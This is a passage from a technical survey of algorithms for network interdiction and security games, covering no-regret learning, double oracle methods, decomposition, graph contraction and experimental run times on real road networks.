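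The capture game with a single target also has only two payoffs, but a maximum-flow algorithm solves it quickly by using the network as well as the payoffs. Any method with a polynomial guarantee has to use structure of this kind. The methods below work if one player has few pure strategies or if payoffs add up over edges.

### Learning from repeated play

Suppose the players repeat the game T times. In round t, the path player uses a mixed strategy x_t and the interdictor chooses a set S_t. The path player's *regret* is the total expected cost over all rounds minus the total cost of the single path that was best in hindsight. The interdictor's regret is the total payoff of the best fixed set minus the total payoff the interdictor achieved. A *no-regret* method keeps the average regret per round close to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

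Such a method leads to an equilibrium. Let x̄ be the average of the strategies x_t, let ȳ choose uniformly among the sets S_t, and let ū be the average expected cost over the T rounds. Then

gap(x̄, ȳ) = [max over S of u(x̄, S) − ū] + [ū − min over f of u(f, ȳ)].

The first bracket is the interdictor's average regret and the second is the path player's. If the interdictor plays a best response to x_t in every round, no fixed set does better in any round, so the first bracket is at most zero. The equilibrium gap is then at most the path player's average regret.

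The best-known no-regret method is *multiplicative weights*. With costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it starts by giving each of the N paths a weight of 1. After each round t, it multiplies the weight of path f by e^(−η u(f, S_t)), where η is a small positive number. In the next round, the path player chooses each path with probability proportional to its weight.

The regret bound comes from following the total weight. By another inequality of Hoeffding's, the total weight after round t is at most its previous value times e^(−η u(x_t, S_t) + η²/8). If the path player's total expected cost is C, the final total is therefore at most N · e^(−ηC + Tη²/8). It is also at least the weight of the best fixed path, e^(−ηC*), where C* is the total cost of that path. Taking logarithms gives

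C − C* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest for η = √(8 ln N / T), where it equals √(T ln N / 2). The average regret is at most ε once

T ≥ ln N / (2ε²).

This is the same formula as Lipton and Young's. The interdictor's final strategy is a uniform mixture of T interdiction sets, so the method finds the kind of list that their proof only shows to exist.

Nehme uses a version of this method for the border game. The smuggler keeps one weight per checkpoint, and the interdictor responds each round by solving a knapsack problem. With 100 checkpoints, the formula gives about 920 rounds for a gap of 0.05 in the probability of evasion, even though the interdictor has too many deployments to list.

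### Exponentially many routes

On a larger network, the path player cannot store a weight for every route. Under the additive payoff this is unnecessary, because a path's total cost is a sum over its edges and its weight is therefore a product of edge factors. If L(e) is the total cost that edge e would have added so far, its factor is e^(−ηL(e)). On a network without cycles, dynamic programming adds up the weights of all routes from each node v to the end:

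Z(end) = 1, and Z(v) = Σ e^(−ηL(e)) Z(w) over all edges e from v to w.

The path player then leaves v along edge e = (v, w) with probability exp(−ηL(e)) Z(w)/Z(v). This gives the multiplicative-weights distribution over all routes while storing only one number per edge. The interdictor can compute the edge probabilities from the same quantities and respond by solving a knapsack problem.

Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, describe a method that needs only a shortest-path algorithm. An opponent can exploit the simplest rule, "follow the leader", which takes the path with the lowest total cost so far. In one of their examples, two options cost 0 and 1/2 in the first round, then 1 and 0, then 0 and 1, and continue alternating. Following the leader costs 1 in every round after the first, while always choosing the same option costs only about half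 as much.

Their *follow-the-perturbed-leader* method prevents this by adding a fresh random amount to every edge's total before each round and taking the shortest path under the changed totals. For a suitable amount of noise, the expected regret over T rounds is at most

2√(D · R · A · T),

where D is the largest number of edges that belong to only one of two paths, R is the highest cost of a path in one round, and A is the largest possible sum of all edge costs in one round.

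The chain with 50 stages and two parallel roads at each stage has 2⁵⁰ routes. If all travel costs are equal, they can be ignored. If, in addition, every penalty is 1 and the interdictor hits k ≤ 50 edges, then D = 100 and R = A = k. For an average regret of 5% of the payoff range, the formula gives 160,000 rounds for follow-the-perturbed-leader, while multiplicative weights need only about 6,930. But follow-the-perturbed-leader works with existing routing software and never needs sums over all routes.

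Because the method draws routes without computing their probabilities, the interdictor cannot respond directly to x_t, but it can run the same method with a knapsack oracle. The expected gap between the two players' average strategies is then at most the sum of the two regret bounds divided by T.

Under the capture payoff, both shortcuts fail because the cost of a path is no longer a sum over its edges. Multiplicative weights still work if one player's strategies are few enough to list. With two checkpoints on 600 edges, for example, the interdictor has 179,700 placements, and about 2,420 rounds are enough for a gap of 5% of the payoff range. But the method gives every placement positive probability from the start, so the path player's mixed-integer program from the previous section would need 179,700 variables b(S). The double oracle algorithm keeps this program much smaller if the restricted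 equilibria use few placements.

### Approximate knapsack solutions

The repeated-play argument also shows what happens if the interdictor solves each knapsack problem only approximately. Suppose the oracle always finds a set whose expected penalty is at least 1 − δ times the largest possible. The expected travel cost is the same for every set, so the interdictor loses at most a fraction δ of the largest expected penalty in each round. No penalty total can exceed the payoff range Δ, because the interdictor could also leave the same route untouched. The interdictor's average regret is therefore at most δΔ. If the path player's average regret is at most εΔ, then

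gap(x̄, ȳ) ≤ (ε + δ)Δ.

With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.01, the payoff that each player's average strategy guarantees differs from the best possible guarantee by at most 5% of the payoff range. The errors in the individual knapsack solutions do not accumulate over the rounds.

The oracle's errors can accumulate if the interdictor learns by follow-the-perturbed-leader, because its answers guide the learning. In Kalai and Vempala's analysis, the approximation factor can compound from round to round, so they require a factor of about 1 + ε/(6T), where T is the number of rounds. For ε = 0.1 and T = 1,000, solutions must be within about 0.002% of the optimum. Knapsack algorithms can reach this accuracy in polynomial time, but a heuristic with a fixed error of a few per cent cannot.

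An error that is small compared with the payoff range can still be large compared with the value. In the patrol game above, the value is 1/2^k, so even a path player who always takes the same route is within 1/2^k of it. But the path player must use all 2^k routes to guarantee at least half the value. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, by Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, studies error relative to the value. If all payoffs are positive and the oracle is accurate to within a factor α, their version of multiplicative weights gives both players strategies within a factor α(1 + ε) of the value. For a player with n pure strategies, it takes on the order of αn ln n / ε² rounds, where the earlier bound had only ln n. They prove that such methods cannot avoid a factor of about n, since in some games every strategy with a small relative error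 uses a number of pure strategies proportional to n.

Hellerstein and colleagues apply their methods to a path-versus-interdiction game on parallel roads. A hider picks one of n locations, and a searcher with a limited budget picks a set of locations to search, each at its own cost. Searching the hider's location succeeds with a probability that depends on the location. The searcher's best response is a knapsack problem, and they conclude that strategies within any chosen factor of optimal can be found in polynomial time. Their theorems don't quite cover this game, because a failed search has a payoff of zero and the player with the oracle is maximising rather than minimising. Their method based on the ellipsoid algorithm still works after small changes, but they describe it as too slow for practical use.

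### Guaranteed rates and exact answers

No-regret methods come with a bound on the number of rounds, but reducing the allowed gap to a tenth multiplies that bound by 100. On the 50-stage chain, the multiplicative-weights bound rises from about 6,930 rounds for a gap of 5% of the payoff range to about 693,000 for 0.5%. On the three parallel roads from the first section, the bound is about 1,980 rounds for a gap of 0.1, while the double oracle algorithm found the exact equilibrium in five rounds.

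One reason for the difference is that x̄ and ȳ give equal weight to every round, including early rounds with poor strategies. The double oracle algorithm solves a linear program in each round and can drop a poor strategy immediately. Each round therefore takes more computation, but the algorithm stops at an exact equilibrium if its oracles are exact. Zhang and Sandholm note that it usually converges quickly in practice, despite their lower bounds.

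The guarantees for no-regret methods also often overstate the number of rounds needed. Hellerstein and colleagues tested their algorithm on a game where a searcher opens boxes one by one to find a hidden object, and each box has its own opening cost. With five boxes and a target of 5% relative error, the guarantee required about 17,000 rounds, but the strategies reached the target after fewer than 1,000. Running the algorithm with a target of 100% was generally faster, taking about 66 rounds with five boxes and leaving average errors below 5%. A planner can avoid unnecessary rounds by computing the equilibrium gap from time to time and stopping when it is small enough, as in the double oracle algorithm.

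## Other ways to split the problem

The double oracle algorithm generates pure strategies for both players. Other methods generate strategies for only one player, shrink the network, or break the game into smaller games. Some find an exact equilibrium, while others give only a bound or an approximation.

### Generating only interdiction sets

Under the additive payoff, the path player doesn't need a list of routes, because a unit flow r captures everything about a mixed strategy that affects the expected cost. Only the interdictor's side is too large to write down when edges differ in interdiction cost. One-sided generation therefore keeps the whole flow in the linear program and adds one constraint for each interdiction set found so far:

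minimise Σ_e T(e) r(e) + θ
subject to θ ≥ Σ_{e ∈ S} P(e) r(e) for every interdiction set S on the list,
r a unit flow.

Here θ is the largest expected penalty from any set on the list. In each round, the algorithm solves this program and then solves a knapsack problem to find the best interdiction set against r. If that set's expected penalty exceeds θ, the algorithm adds the set to the list. Otherwise r is optimal in the full game, and the dual variables of the constraints are the interdictor's equilibrium probabilities. Because there are finitely many interdiction sets, the algorithm reaches an exact equilibrium if it solves each knapsack problem exactly.

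The program's optimal value is a lower bound on the value of the game, because missing constraints can only lower the minimum. This bound never falls from one round to the next. The travel cost of r plus the knapsack optimum gives an upper bound. On the three parallel roads from the first section, starting with road 1 on the interdictor's list, the rounds are:

| Round | Roads on the interdictor's list | Path player's strategy | Bounds on v |
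|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | [2, 6] |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | [3, 7] |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | [10/3, 10/3] |

The double oracle algorithm took five rounds because it also had to discover roads 2 and 3 for the path player.

The drawback is the size of the program. One map that Černý and colleagues use has 56,410 nodes and 158,676 edges, so every round would require a linear program with 158,677 variables. The double oracle algorithm uses a route search and a small table instead, which suits their aim of running on handheld devices without complex optimisation software. McMahan and colleagues write a flow program like the one above, with every sensor placement listed from the start, and find that their oracle-based algorithms are at least ten times faster than solving it directly.

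One-sided generation does not carry over to the capture payoff, where a flow does not determine the expected payoff.

### Benders decomposition and a single fixed set

The roles can also be reversed, so that the linear program contains the interdictor's edge probabilities h and the algorithm generates paths:

maximise z
subject to z ≤ Σ_{e ∈ f} (T(e) + P(e) h(e)) for every path f on the list,
0 ≤ h(e) ≤ 1 for every edge e, and Σ_e h(e) ≤ k.

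A shortest-path algorithm supplies the next path. With equal interdiction costs, this method also ends at an exact equilibrium.

*Shortest-Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) uses a similar method, *Benders decomposition*, for the sequential game, where the path player sees the blocked edges. Benders decomposition splits a problem into a master problem, which sets some of the variables, and a subproblem, which works out the consequences and returns a new constraint. Here, the master problem is the program above with every h(e) required to be 0 or 1 and the actual interdiction costs in the budget constraint. The subproblem finds the shortest path after the interdiction.

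On the three roads, both versions start by hitting road 1, and the path player's best response is road 2. With both on the list, the fractional version hits road 1 with probability 5/8 and road 2 with probability 3/8, which gives z = 3.5. It then adds road 3 and ends at z = 10/3. The whole-number version cannot divide the hit, so its best choice is still road 1, with z = 2. The shortest remaining path also has length 2, so this version stops. The result solves the sequential game exactly but is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

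Israeli and Wood add extra constraints, which they call supervalid inequalities, to the master problem. Such a constraint may remove optimal solutions, but only if the best solution found so far is already optimal. Suppose the interdictor has tried a set S and the shortest path was f. Any set that beats the best one found so far must make f longer than it was under S, so it must hit at least one edge of f that S missed. Each constraint of this kind requires at least one edge from a list, so together they form a set cover problem, which Israeli and Wood's second algorithm uses as its master. They report that their decompositions are orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem as one mixed-integer program.

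### Patrols as flows on a growing subgraph

*Efficient Resource Allocation for Protecting Coral Reef Ecosystems* (Yin and An, 2016) combines a flow for one player with generated strategies for both. Patrol boats guard a marine park, and an attacker sails to one zone and mines coral there for as long as seems worthwhile. The boats and the attacker move through a layered graph of places and times. The probability of detection is the sum of a detection factor D(e) for every boat on every edge e it shares with the attacker, capped at 1.

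Their algorithm, CDOG, lists the attacker's routes individually but stores the patrols as a flow on a subgraph:

1. Start with a small subgraph for the patrols and a few attacker routes.
2. Solve a linear program for the best patrol flow on the subgraph against those routes.
3. Find the best patrol plan on the full graph against the attacker's current mixture, and add its edges to the subgraph.
4. Find the attacker's best route and mining time against the current patrol flow, and add them to the list.
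5. Repeat until neither the subgraph nor the list grows.

Adding edges to the subgraph makes more patrols available than adding a single pure strategy does. In the earlier network with 20 stages and two roads per stage, the all-left and all-right routes together contain every edge. Once both are in the subgraph, the flow can represent mixtures of all 1,048,576 routes, while the double oracle algorithm would have only those two routes on its list.

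CDOG does not preserve the exact equilibrium, because its linear program caps the average over all days at 1 instead of capping each day's value. Like RANGER, it can predict detection probabilities that no mixture of patrols achieves on every route at once.

The linear program therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's payoff. Step 3 counts detection correctly for each patrol plan, so CDOG may stop before its subgraph contains everything the program could use. The bound is still valid, because no actual patrol does better than the program's value against the attacker's final mixture. In Yin and An's tests, the patrols' true utility was around 90% of the theoretical bound even with detection factors of up to 1.

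The full linear program ran out of memory beyond 20 zones and 20 time points, while CDOG solved games with 40 zones in about six minutes. Yin and An compare this with an earlier double oracle algorithm that took about nine hours on a graph with about 200 nodes, equivalent to 10 zones and 20 time points.

### Routes against single sensor sites

Sometimes one player's set of strategies can be reduced without loss. *The Price of Covertness* (Hu, Jin and Yang, 2026) studies a vehicle that crosses a body of water with uncertain currents while a defender tries to detect it. The defender can divide a sensing budget among several sites in infinitely many ways. The payoff is the vehicle's *leakage*, the expected amount of statistical evidence it gives away before it arrives.

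On any fixed route, leakage is a convex function of the sensing allocation, so an even split between two sites produces at most the average of the leakages from putting the whole budget at one site or the other. The defender can therefore replace any split with a lottery that puts the whole budget at one site, chosen with probability equal to its share of the split, without lowering the expected leakage. In an example with two sites, the best fixed split guarantees a leakage of 1.79, while the best lottery guarantees an expected leakage of 2.40.

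With S sites, the defender can be restricted to S pure strategies without changing the value of the game. The algorithm lists all S and generates only routes. Hu and colleagues also prove that the vehicle has an equilibrium strategy with at most S routes. Each route can be represented as a point whose S coordinates are its leakages against the S sites. At equilibrium, all the routes in use have the same expected leakage against the defender's lottery, so their points lie in a space of at most S − 1 dimensions, where any weighted average of the points can be formed from at most S of them.

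A vehicle with a better estimate of the current makes fewer conspicuous corrections, so a detour through water that improves this estimate can reduce leakage later. In one example, a route that took 21% longer reduced leakage by 39%. An ordinary shortest-path calculation is therefore not enough to find a best response, and the oracle tracks the vehicle's uncertainty as well as its position.

In a game with four sites, Hu and colleagues needed seven oracle calls. The vehicle mixed four of the generated routes, the defender used all four sites, and the upper and lower bounds agreed to within 0.4% of the game's value of 3.06. This gap does not include the error from approximating open water with a grid. For example, the fastest crossing takes 7.218 time units on the grid but 7.020 in open water, a difference of almost 3%.

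### Contracting the road network

Another approach removes most of the network before solving the game. Iwashita, Ohori and colleagues, in *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games with Cut-Based Graph Contraction* (2016), do this for the capture payoff with several targets. They choose a set C of candidate edges for checkpoints and *contract* every other edge, which means merging its two endpoints into one node. A merged node takes the worth of its most valuable target.

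If travel is possible in both directions, the path player can move freely within a merged node, because the roads inside it never have checkpoints. The contracted game therefore has the same value as the original game with checkpoints restricted to C. This equals the true value exactly when some optimal interdictor strategy uses only edges in C. Otherwise the contracted game overstates the path player's payoff, but the interdictor's optimal strategy in it still guarantees the computed value on the original map.

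Contraction often leaves several parallel edges between the same two nodes. Iwashita and colleagues merge w parallel edges into one edge with capacity w. If the interdictor places d checkpoints on it, the path player gets through with probability 1 − d/w. Merging them never changes the game's value, because the parallel edges are interchangeable.

In RANGER's four-edge network, where the interdictor has two checkpoints, merging the three parallel edges reduces the payoff table from six routes and six placements to two of each:

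| | Two checkpoints on the parallel edges | One on a parallel edge, one on the last edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to target 1** | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Go to target 2** | 2/3 | 0 |

The interdictor chooses the first column with probability 2/3, and the value is 4/9, as before. If C contained only the three parallel edges, the two targets would merge into one node worth 2, and the value would rise to 2/3.

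The main difficulty is choosing C. Iwashita and colleagues prove that a best choice can consist entirely of cuts that separate one or more targets from all the start nodes. Their heuristic, MiCANS, starts with a minimum cut around the most valuable targets. It then solves the contracted game, adds a minimum cut around the targets that the path player now attacks, and repeats these two steps until C stops growing. On the four-edge network, it starts with the last edge, which fully protects target 2. The path player switches to target 1, so MiCANS adds the three parallel edges and finds the exact value.

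MiCANS does not always find an optimal strategy, since the best cuts are not always minimum cuts. On random grid-like road networks, it found one in 7,342 of 7,412 cases, and in the worst of the other 70, the expected damage was 12.9% above the optimum. Trying minimum cuts around every combination of targets left only three failures, but took about nine times as long. Iwashita and colleagues give no general bound on the error. A planner who needs an exact equilibrium can start the double oracle algorithm from MiCANS's placements, which made the algorithm about five times faster in preliminary tests.

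### One game for each vehicle

When several vehicles make deliveries, Černý and colleagues propose computing a delivery plan first, possibly with a rough model of the opponent, and then solving a separate routing game for each vehicle. This keeps the games small, but the interdictor has one budget for all the vehicles. If every game gives the interdictor the full budget, the resulting routes guard against a combination of attacks that exceeds it.

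Suppose vehicle 1 can take a fast road with travel cost 1 or a slow road with travel cost 2. Each road has a penalty of 4. Vehicle 2 has to cross a bridge with travel cost 1 and penalty 6. The interdictor can hit one edge.

In its own game, vehicle 1 takes each road half the time, for an expected cost of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. Vehicle 2's expected cost is 7, so the separate games give a total of 10.5. But the interdictor cannot hit both vehicles. Its best response to these strategies is to always hit the bridge, for a total cost of 1.5 + 1 + 6 = 8.5. Vehicle 1 would then do better to always take the fast road, which lowers the total to 8, the value of the joint game.

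In general, the sum of the separate values is an upper bound on the value of the joint game. The separate strategies guarantee at least that bound but are not necessarily an equilibrium.

Under the additive payoff with equal interdiction costs, there is no need to accept this loss. The linear program from the section on additive payoffs can contain one flow rᵢ for each vehicle i, with penalties Pᵢ(e):

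minimise Σᵢ Σ_e T(e) rᵢ(e) + kλ + Σ_e μ(e)
subject to λ + μ(e) ≥ Σᵢ Pᵢ(e) rᵢ(e) for every edge e,
every rᵢ a unit flow for its own trip, λ ≥ 0, and μ(e) ≥ 0 for every edge e.

If the vehicles share no edges, this program can also be split exactly into one problem per vehicle. For a fixed λ, each vehicle separately minimises its own travel cost plus Σ_e max(0, Pᵢ(e) rᵢ(e) − λ). The planner adds kλ to the sum of the results and chooses the λ that minimises the total. Here λ acts as the value of one hit, and only edges where a vehicle's expected penalty exceeds λ add to its travel cost. In the example, vehicle 1 takes the fast road for any λ between 4 and 6, which gives the correct total of 8.

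Separate games also lose the coordination between vehicles. Under the additive payoff this does not affect the expected cost, but other objectives depend on it. Suppose that two trucks each take one of two roads with probability 1/2, and the interdictor blocks one road at random:

| How the trucks choose | At least one truck arrives | Both trucks arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 3/4 | 1/4 |
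| Always the same road | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always different roads | 1 | 0 |

The trucks should take different roads if one delivery is enough, and the same road if each carries half of a machine. If we model each truck as a separate game, we cannot distinguish these cases.

In *Contested Logistics*, Černý and colleagues instead solve the joint game, where a pure strategy contains a route for every vehicle. Goods can change vehicles at warehouses, and the planner can adjust the loads after seeing the interdiction. In one scenario, the planner has two trains and two trucks in southern England, and the interdictor has two interdictions. At equilibrium, one train sometimes takes a different line and leaves its goods for the trucks to deliver. The other train follows practically the same route every time, so the interdictor could always stop it. In one of its four plans, the interdictor instead uses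 both interdictions on the first train's possible lines, because that train has a shorter trip and can deliver more. A separate game for the predictable train would miss this plan, since the interdictor would have nothing else to attack. The joint game is exact, but computing a best response is NP-hard for both players.

### Series-parallel networks and attackers who change course

So far the path player has had to choose a complete route in advance. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) lets an intruder in a computer system change course along the way. Each edge is a security control, such as a password check, and the intruder can try any control currently within reach. An attempt on edge e takes time ℓ(e) and may fail. Repeated failures make success less likely and eventually lock the intruder out. An intruder who reaches the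 target at time t earns exp(−ρt), where ρ > 0 sets how quickly the reward shrinks with delay.

The defender divides a fixed total delay among the controls and does not need to randomise. The intruder's payoff is convex in the delays and the defender wants it to be low, so the average of several allocations is at least as good for the defender as a lottery over them. In the covert navigation game, the defender wanted a convex payoff to be high, which favoured a lottery.

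The intruder has exponentially many contingency plans, but Tan and colleagues compute an optimal one in polynomial time if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning that it can be built from single edges by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. The method assigns each available control a number, its *index*, and the intruder always tries the control with the highest index.

The index is the size of the guaranteed payment for which the intruder would just be willing to give up on that control. For a control that leads directly to the target, let p be the chance of success and β = e^(−ρℓ(e)) the discount for one attempt. An intruder who can collect a payment α now, or make one more attempt first, is indifferent if

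α = β(p + (1 − p)α), which gives α = βp / (1 − β(1 − p)).

If success only opens further controls, the value of continuing from there replaces the reward of 1. A control's index depends on its own state and on what lies behind it, but not on the state of the alternatives beside it. Tan and colleagues can therefore compute all the indices by working through the nested parts of the network. This takes on the order of Q × d steps, where Q is the total number of attempts the controls allow and d is the depth of the nesting.

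In one of the paper's examples, with ρ = 1, an attempt on control A always succeeds and leads straight to the target, but takes 2.5 units of time. An attempt on control B always succeeds after 1 unit and opens 20 further controls, each of which allows a single attempt that takes 0.1 units and succeeds with probability 0.1. The index is about 0.082 for A, 0.177 for B and 0.487 for each of the 20 controls behind B. The intruder therefore starts with B, tries the controls behind it one by one, and tries A only if all 20 fail. The expected payoff is about 0.177.

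Splitting this network into separate routes would give the wrong answer. If each of the 20 controls had its own copy of B in front of it, the intruder would have to get past B again before every new attempt. Control A would then look best, but in the real network it yields only 0.082.

The defender minimises a convex function, so Tan and colleagues use the exact slopes of the intruder's payoff to improve the allocation step by step. This approaches the defender's optimum without generating any strategies. In their tests, computing the indices took less than 15 seconds on every network, while a standard solver that tracked every possible state did not finish within 15 minutes on any of them.

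These results depend on the network being series-parallel. A single link between the middles of two parallel routes violates this condition, so most road maps do not qualify. Tan and colleagues also prove that the intruder's problem becomes weakly NP-hard if some stages require the intruder to succeed on all of several parallel branches instead of only one.

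## What experiments on road networks show

On one map of southern Mumbai, the time needed to solve the capture game with four checkpoints fell from more than nine hours in 2011 to about half a minute in 2013. Under the additive payoff, tests from 2025 took less than a minute and a half on a map with 158,676 edges. Both results come from double oracle algorithms, which ran far faster than the worst-case bounds suggest. The results are hard to compare because the games, stopping rules and oracles all differ.

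### Capture payoffs in southern Mumbai

Jain and colleagues tested their double oracle algorithm, RUGGED, on three road maps of southern Mumbai, with two to four targets inspired by the 2008 attacks and two to four start nodes where an attacker might arrive by sea. RUGGED stops only when neither oracle can find a better strategy to add to the restricted game, so the times below are for exact equilibria. The tests ran on a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory.

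| Nodes on the map | 1 checkpoint | 2 checkpoints | 3 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.91 s | 6.43 s | 22.58 s | 33.42 s |
| 129 | 6.63 s | 32.55 s | 486 s | 3,140 s |
| 252 | 17.19 s | 626 s | 2,014 s | 34,345 s |

On the largest map, going from one checkpoint to four multiplies the run time by about 2,000. The effect of map size alone is harder to read from the table, because the larger maps also had more start nodes and targets.

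The number of edges doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to solve. Jain and colleagues also built artificial networks where every node has an edge to every later node. With 40 nodes, such a network has 780 edges, more than the largest Mumbai map, but RUGGED needed only 108 seconds on average to place five checkpoints. These networks are defined with a single start node and a single target, so a maximum-flow algorithm would solve them almost at once, but RUGGED doesn't use this shortcut. The smallest cut has 39 edges, so the path player gets past the five checkpoints with probability 34/39.

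On a similar network with 50 nodes and two checkpoints, RUGGED took about 310 rounds to reach the exact equilibrium. The gap was down to 1% of the largest target value after about 210 rounds, so a planner who accepts that error can skip roughly the last third of the rounds.

Jain and colleagues also measured how much the interdictor loses by using RANGER, the method that adds up edge probabilities as if they were capture probabilities. They ran 30 trials for each type and size of network, with two checkpoints and three targets worth up to 1,000 each. They used comb sampling to turn RANGER's edge probabilities into checkpoint placements, and the exact path oracle to find the best attack against those placements.

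| Network | RANGER suboptimal | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai, 45 nodes | 90% of trials | 215 | 721 |
| Mumbai, 129 nodes | 100% | 250 | 489 |
| Chain, 10 nodes | 30% | 210 | 472 |
| Chain, 20 nodes | 37% | 259 | 599 |

The chains have two or three parallel edges at each stage, like the four-edge network on which RANGER can be wrong by an unlimited factor. But RANGER was right more often on the chains than on the city maps, so its failures are not limited to networks designed to make it fail. The average errors seem to cover only the trials where it was wrong, because on the 10-node chains, errors of at most 472 in 30% of the trials cannot average 210 over all of them. Even so, an error of 215 to 250 is large when the average target is worth 500.

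### The whole city two years later

In 2013, Jain and colleagues introduced SNARES, a version of RUGGED that starts with better lists of strategies and tries a quick heuristic before each exact oracle call.

SNARES builds its starting lists from a minimum cut around the most valuable target. It takes several placements of checkpoints on this cut and, for each one, adds a short route that avoids those checkpoints. The quick checkpoint oracle greedily chooses the edge that would stop the most expected damage from the routes not yet blocked, then repeats. The quick path oracle modifies Dijkstra's algorithm so that it doesn't count the same interdiction set twice along a route. If a quick oracle fails to improve on the restricted game by more than 0.001, SNARES calls the exact oracle, so a quick oracle cannot end the algorithm too early.

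The greedy oracle always prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the damage that the best placement would prevent. Jain and colleagues show that this guarantee extends to the whole game, so an interdictor who never calls the exact checkpoint oracle still ends up with a strategy at least as good as playing optimally 63% of the time and leaving every road open otherwise.

To see which change matters most, they ran several versions on 30 random networks with 50 nodes, five targets and three checkpoints:

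| Version | Average run time |
|---|---|
| RUGGED | 330 s |
| RUGGED with random starting placements | 435 s |
| RUGGED with starting lists from the minimum cut | 77 s |
| RUGGED with the greedy checkpoint oracle | 34 s |
| RUGGED with both quick oracles | 4.5 s |

Poor starting strategies are worse than none, because they enlarge the oracles' programs without bringing the players closer to equilibrium. With both quick oracles, the algorithm needed the exact path oracle in 16% of rounds and the exact checkpoint oracle in less than 2%, which suggests that heuristics have more trouble finding improving routes than improving checkpoint placements.

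The difference in running time grows with the size of the network. On networks with 150 nodes, RUGGED took 6,021 seconds on average and SNARES took 6.5, about 0.1% as long. (Jain and colleagues give 1.08%, which misplaces the decimal point.) With 200 nodes, RUGGED ran out of memory on 26 of the 30 networks.

On the 252-node map of southern Mumbai with four checkpoints, SNARES took 31 seconds instead of 34,345. The longer time comes from the 2011 tests, so a faster computer may explain some of the improvement. But the ratio was similar on the random networks, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the algorithm.

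SNARES could also solve the game on the road map of the entire city, with 9,503 nodes and 20,416 edges. These are the average times for three start nodes:

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 s | 27 s |
| 5 | 1,209 s | 7,289 s |
| 10 | 27 s | 130 s |
| 15 | 13 s | 101 s |

The game is hardest to solve with five checkpoints, when solving it with eight targets takes about two hours. With one checkpoint, the interdictor has few sensible choices. With 15, the interdictor can probably close whole cuts around the valuable targets. Between these extremes, there are enough checkpoints to combine in many ways but too few to protect everything. Testing a solver with only very few or very many checkpoints would therefore overstate its performance.

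### Patrols that move and goods that change vehicles

Later work on capture payoffs mostly made the games more realistic instead of using larger maps. For the game where police cars try to intercept a fleeing bank robber, a double oracle algorithm from 2017 combines exact and approximate oracles and handles networks with hundreds of intersections.

On the layered graphs, where both the patrol and the path player move, Černý and colleagues compare the double oracle algorithm with the linear program over the full payoff table. They allow each method six hours per game and stop the double oracle algorithm at a gap of 0.001. Their map of Lower Manhattan, which merges nearby intersections and divides streets into pieces about one block long, has 87 nodes and 191 edges. In one game on this map, the path player only has to avoid the patrol until time runs out. In the other, the path player must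 also reach a target and stay long enough to plant a bomb.

The full linear program fails to solve even modestly sized games within six hours. The double oracle algorithm is much faster, and stopping each oracle after one second makes it up to about three times faster still on the Manhattan map. The final lists of strategies are almost the same length with or without this limit. The equilibrium uses between a fifth and a half of the generated strategies, which are a tiny fraction of all the routes, so the algorithm spends little effort on strategies it never uses.

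Run times sometimes fall when the number of routes rises. In a game about poaching in Minnewaska State Park, New York, the value of a place depends on its distance z from several animal habitats. Beyond about 10¹⁰ routes, allowing more time steps made some games faster to solve. The extra steps let the poacher reach places very close to a habitat, where 1/z gave very large values, so the poacher almost always went there. When Černý and colleagues replaced 1/z with e^(−z), which never exceeds 1, the effect disappeared.

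Run times also depend on how the reward changes with the time of exit. In another set of games, a path player who leaves the network at time t without being caught by the patrol receives γ^t. If γ is below 1, the path player hurries to an exit. If γ is above 1, the reward grows with time, so the path player tries to stay longer. This requires a much less predictable strategy with many more routes, and run times on a 5 × 5 grid rise steeply. Changes in γ made less difference on a map of Bakhmut, in Ukraine, with 721 nodes and 1,229 edges, because the players start far apart there and their early moves hardly matter.

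The joint game for several delivery vehicles is harder still. Černý and colleagues test it on artificial grids of 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 nodes, with a tolerance of 0.01 and a limit of five seconds for each mixed-integer program. If every edge has an interdiction cost of 1, a budget of 4 makes the game trivial, because the interdictor can cut the vehicles off from their destinations. The Mumbai game with 15 checkpoints was similarly quick to solve. With random interdiction costs, run time differs more between a budget of 1 and larger budgets.

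The largest of these grids has only 49 nodes, but each call to the path player's oracle has to plan several routes as well as the loads and the transfers between vehicles. The time limit also means that the apparent gap can fall below 0.01 before the true gap does.

### Additive payoffs on larger maps

The largest tests with additive payoffs use the supply-routing model developed with the U.S. Office of Naval Research. They cover three trips, with budgets from 1 to 6, on road maps from OpenStreetMap, a free map database. The algorithm stops when the equilibrium gap is at most 0.1.

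| Trip | Nodes | Edges | Time, budget 1 | Time, budget 6 | Rounds, budget 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 10,440 | 28,316 | 2.4 s | 8.8 s | 99 |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 56,410 | 158,676 | 20.1 s | 84.1 s | 140 |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 5,730 | 18,110 | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 49 |

A hit on an ordinary road has a penalty of 1, and a hit on a bridge or similar elevated road has a penalty of 3. Interdiction costs are highest near the start and end of the trip. An edge right beside either one costs more than the whole budget, so the interdictor cannot choose it.

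At a budget of 6, each round takes about 0.05 seconds on the Ukrainian map, 0.09 on the Miramar map and 0.6 on the Twentynine Palms map. This is between 3 and 4 microseconds per edge on all three maps, so the time per round grows only slightly faster than the number of edges, even though the route search and the knapsack solver are unoptimised.

The number of rounds also stays small. On the Twentynine Palms map, the path player could in principle need to mix up to m − n + 2 = 102,268 routes, as explained in the section on the number of rounds, but the algorithm reached its tolerance after adding at most 140 routes. The exponential growth in Zhang and Sandholm's constructed games does not appear here.

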